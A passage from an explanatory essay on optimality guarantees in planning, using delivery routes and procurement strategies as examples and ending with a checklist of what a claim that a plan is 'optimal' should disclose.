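Delivery companies are in the best position to use these guarantees because they can list their vehicles, addresses and delivery times, and they see the results every day. Suppose a set of routes costs £10,000 and is guaranteed to cost at most 3 per cent more than the cheapest possible set. No alternative costs less than about £9,709, so the company can save at most about £291 by searching for longer. If the vans have to leave at six, it should use the routes it has and replan when a road closes.

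Nobody can write down exactly what each action in a procurement strategy will achieve, so no validator can check the whole plan. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that sound checkers are infeasible for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge (know-how that people can't fully put into words). It adds that without such checkers, it is easier to mistake a language model for a critic as good as any other. A statistical guarantee is no easier to get, because results take years and few organisations will run 300 similar programmes.

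Some parts of the strategy can still have guarantees. A spreadsheet can check that the costs add up, and a scheduling program can check that no stage starts before the work it depends on is finished. Outside estimates and the bias tests described earlier can reveal some errors of judgment. A firm rule can also limit the damage if the strategy is wrong. For example, if total spending is capped at a tenth of the budget until a prototype passes its tests, a strategy that fails at that stage can waste no more than that tenth.

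### What a claim of optimality should disclose

Anyone who calls a plan "optimal" should disclose:

- what the plan minimises, such as time, money or the number of actions
- where the cost estimates came from, and whether anyone corrected them for the optimizer's curse
- which actions and restrictions the domain description includes, and who compared it with the real situation
- whether the planner proved that no better plan exists or stopped early, and what lower bound it had reached
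- what the proof assumes, including whether the search heuristic is admissible
- which program checked the plan and the proof
- how old the data are, and what change would make a new plan necessary

If the claim rests on tests instead of a proof, the developer should also report the number and kind of tasks, the number of failures and the model version.

For the delivery company, two sentences cover most of this: "At Monday's travel times, these routes cost £10,000, and no routes that meet every delivery time cost less than £9,709. We will plan again if a road closes." Until the two figures are equal, nobody knows whether the routes are optimal.
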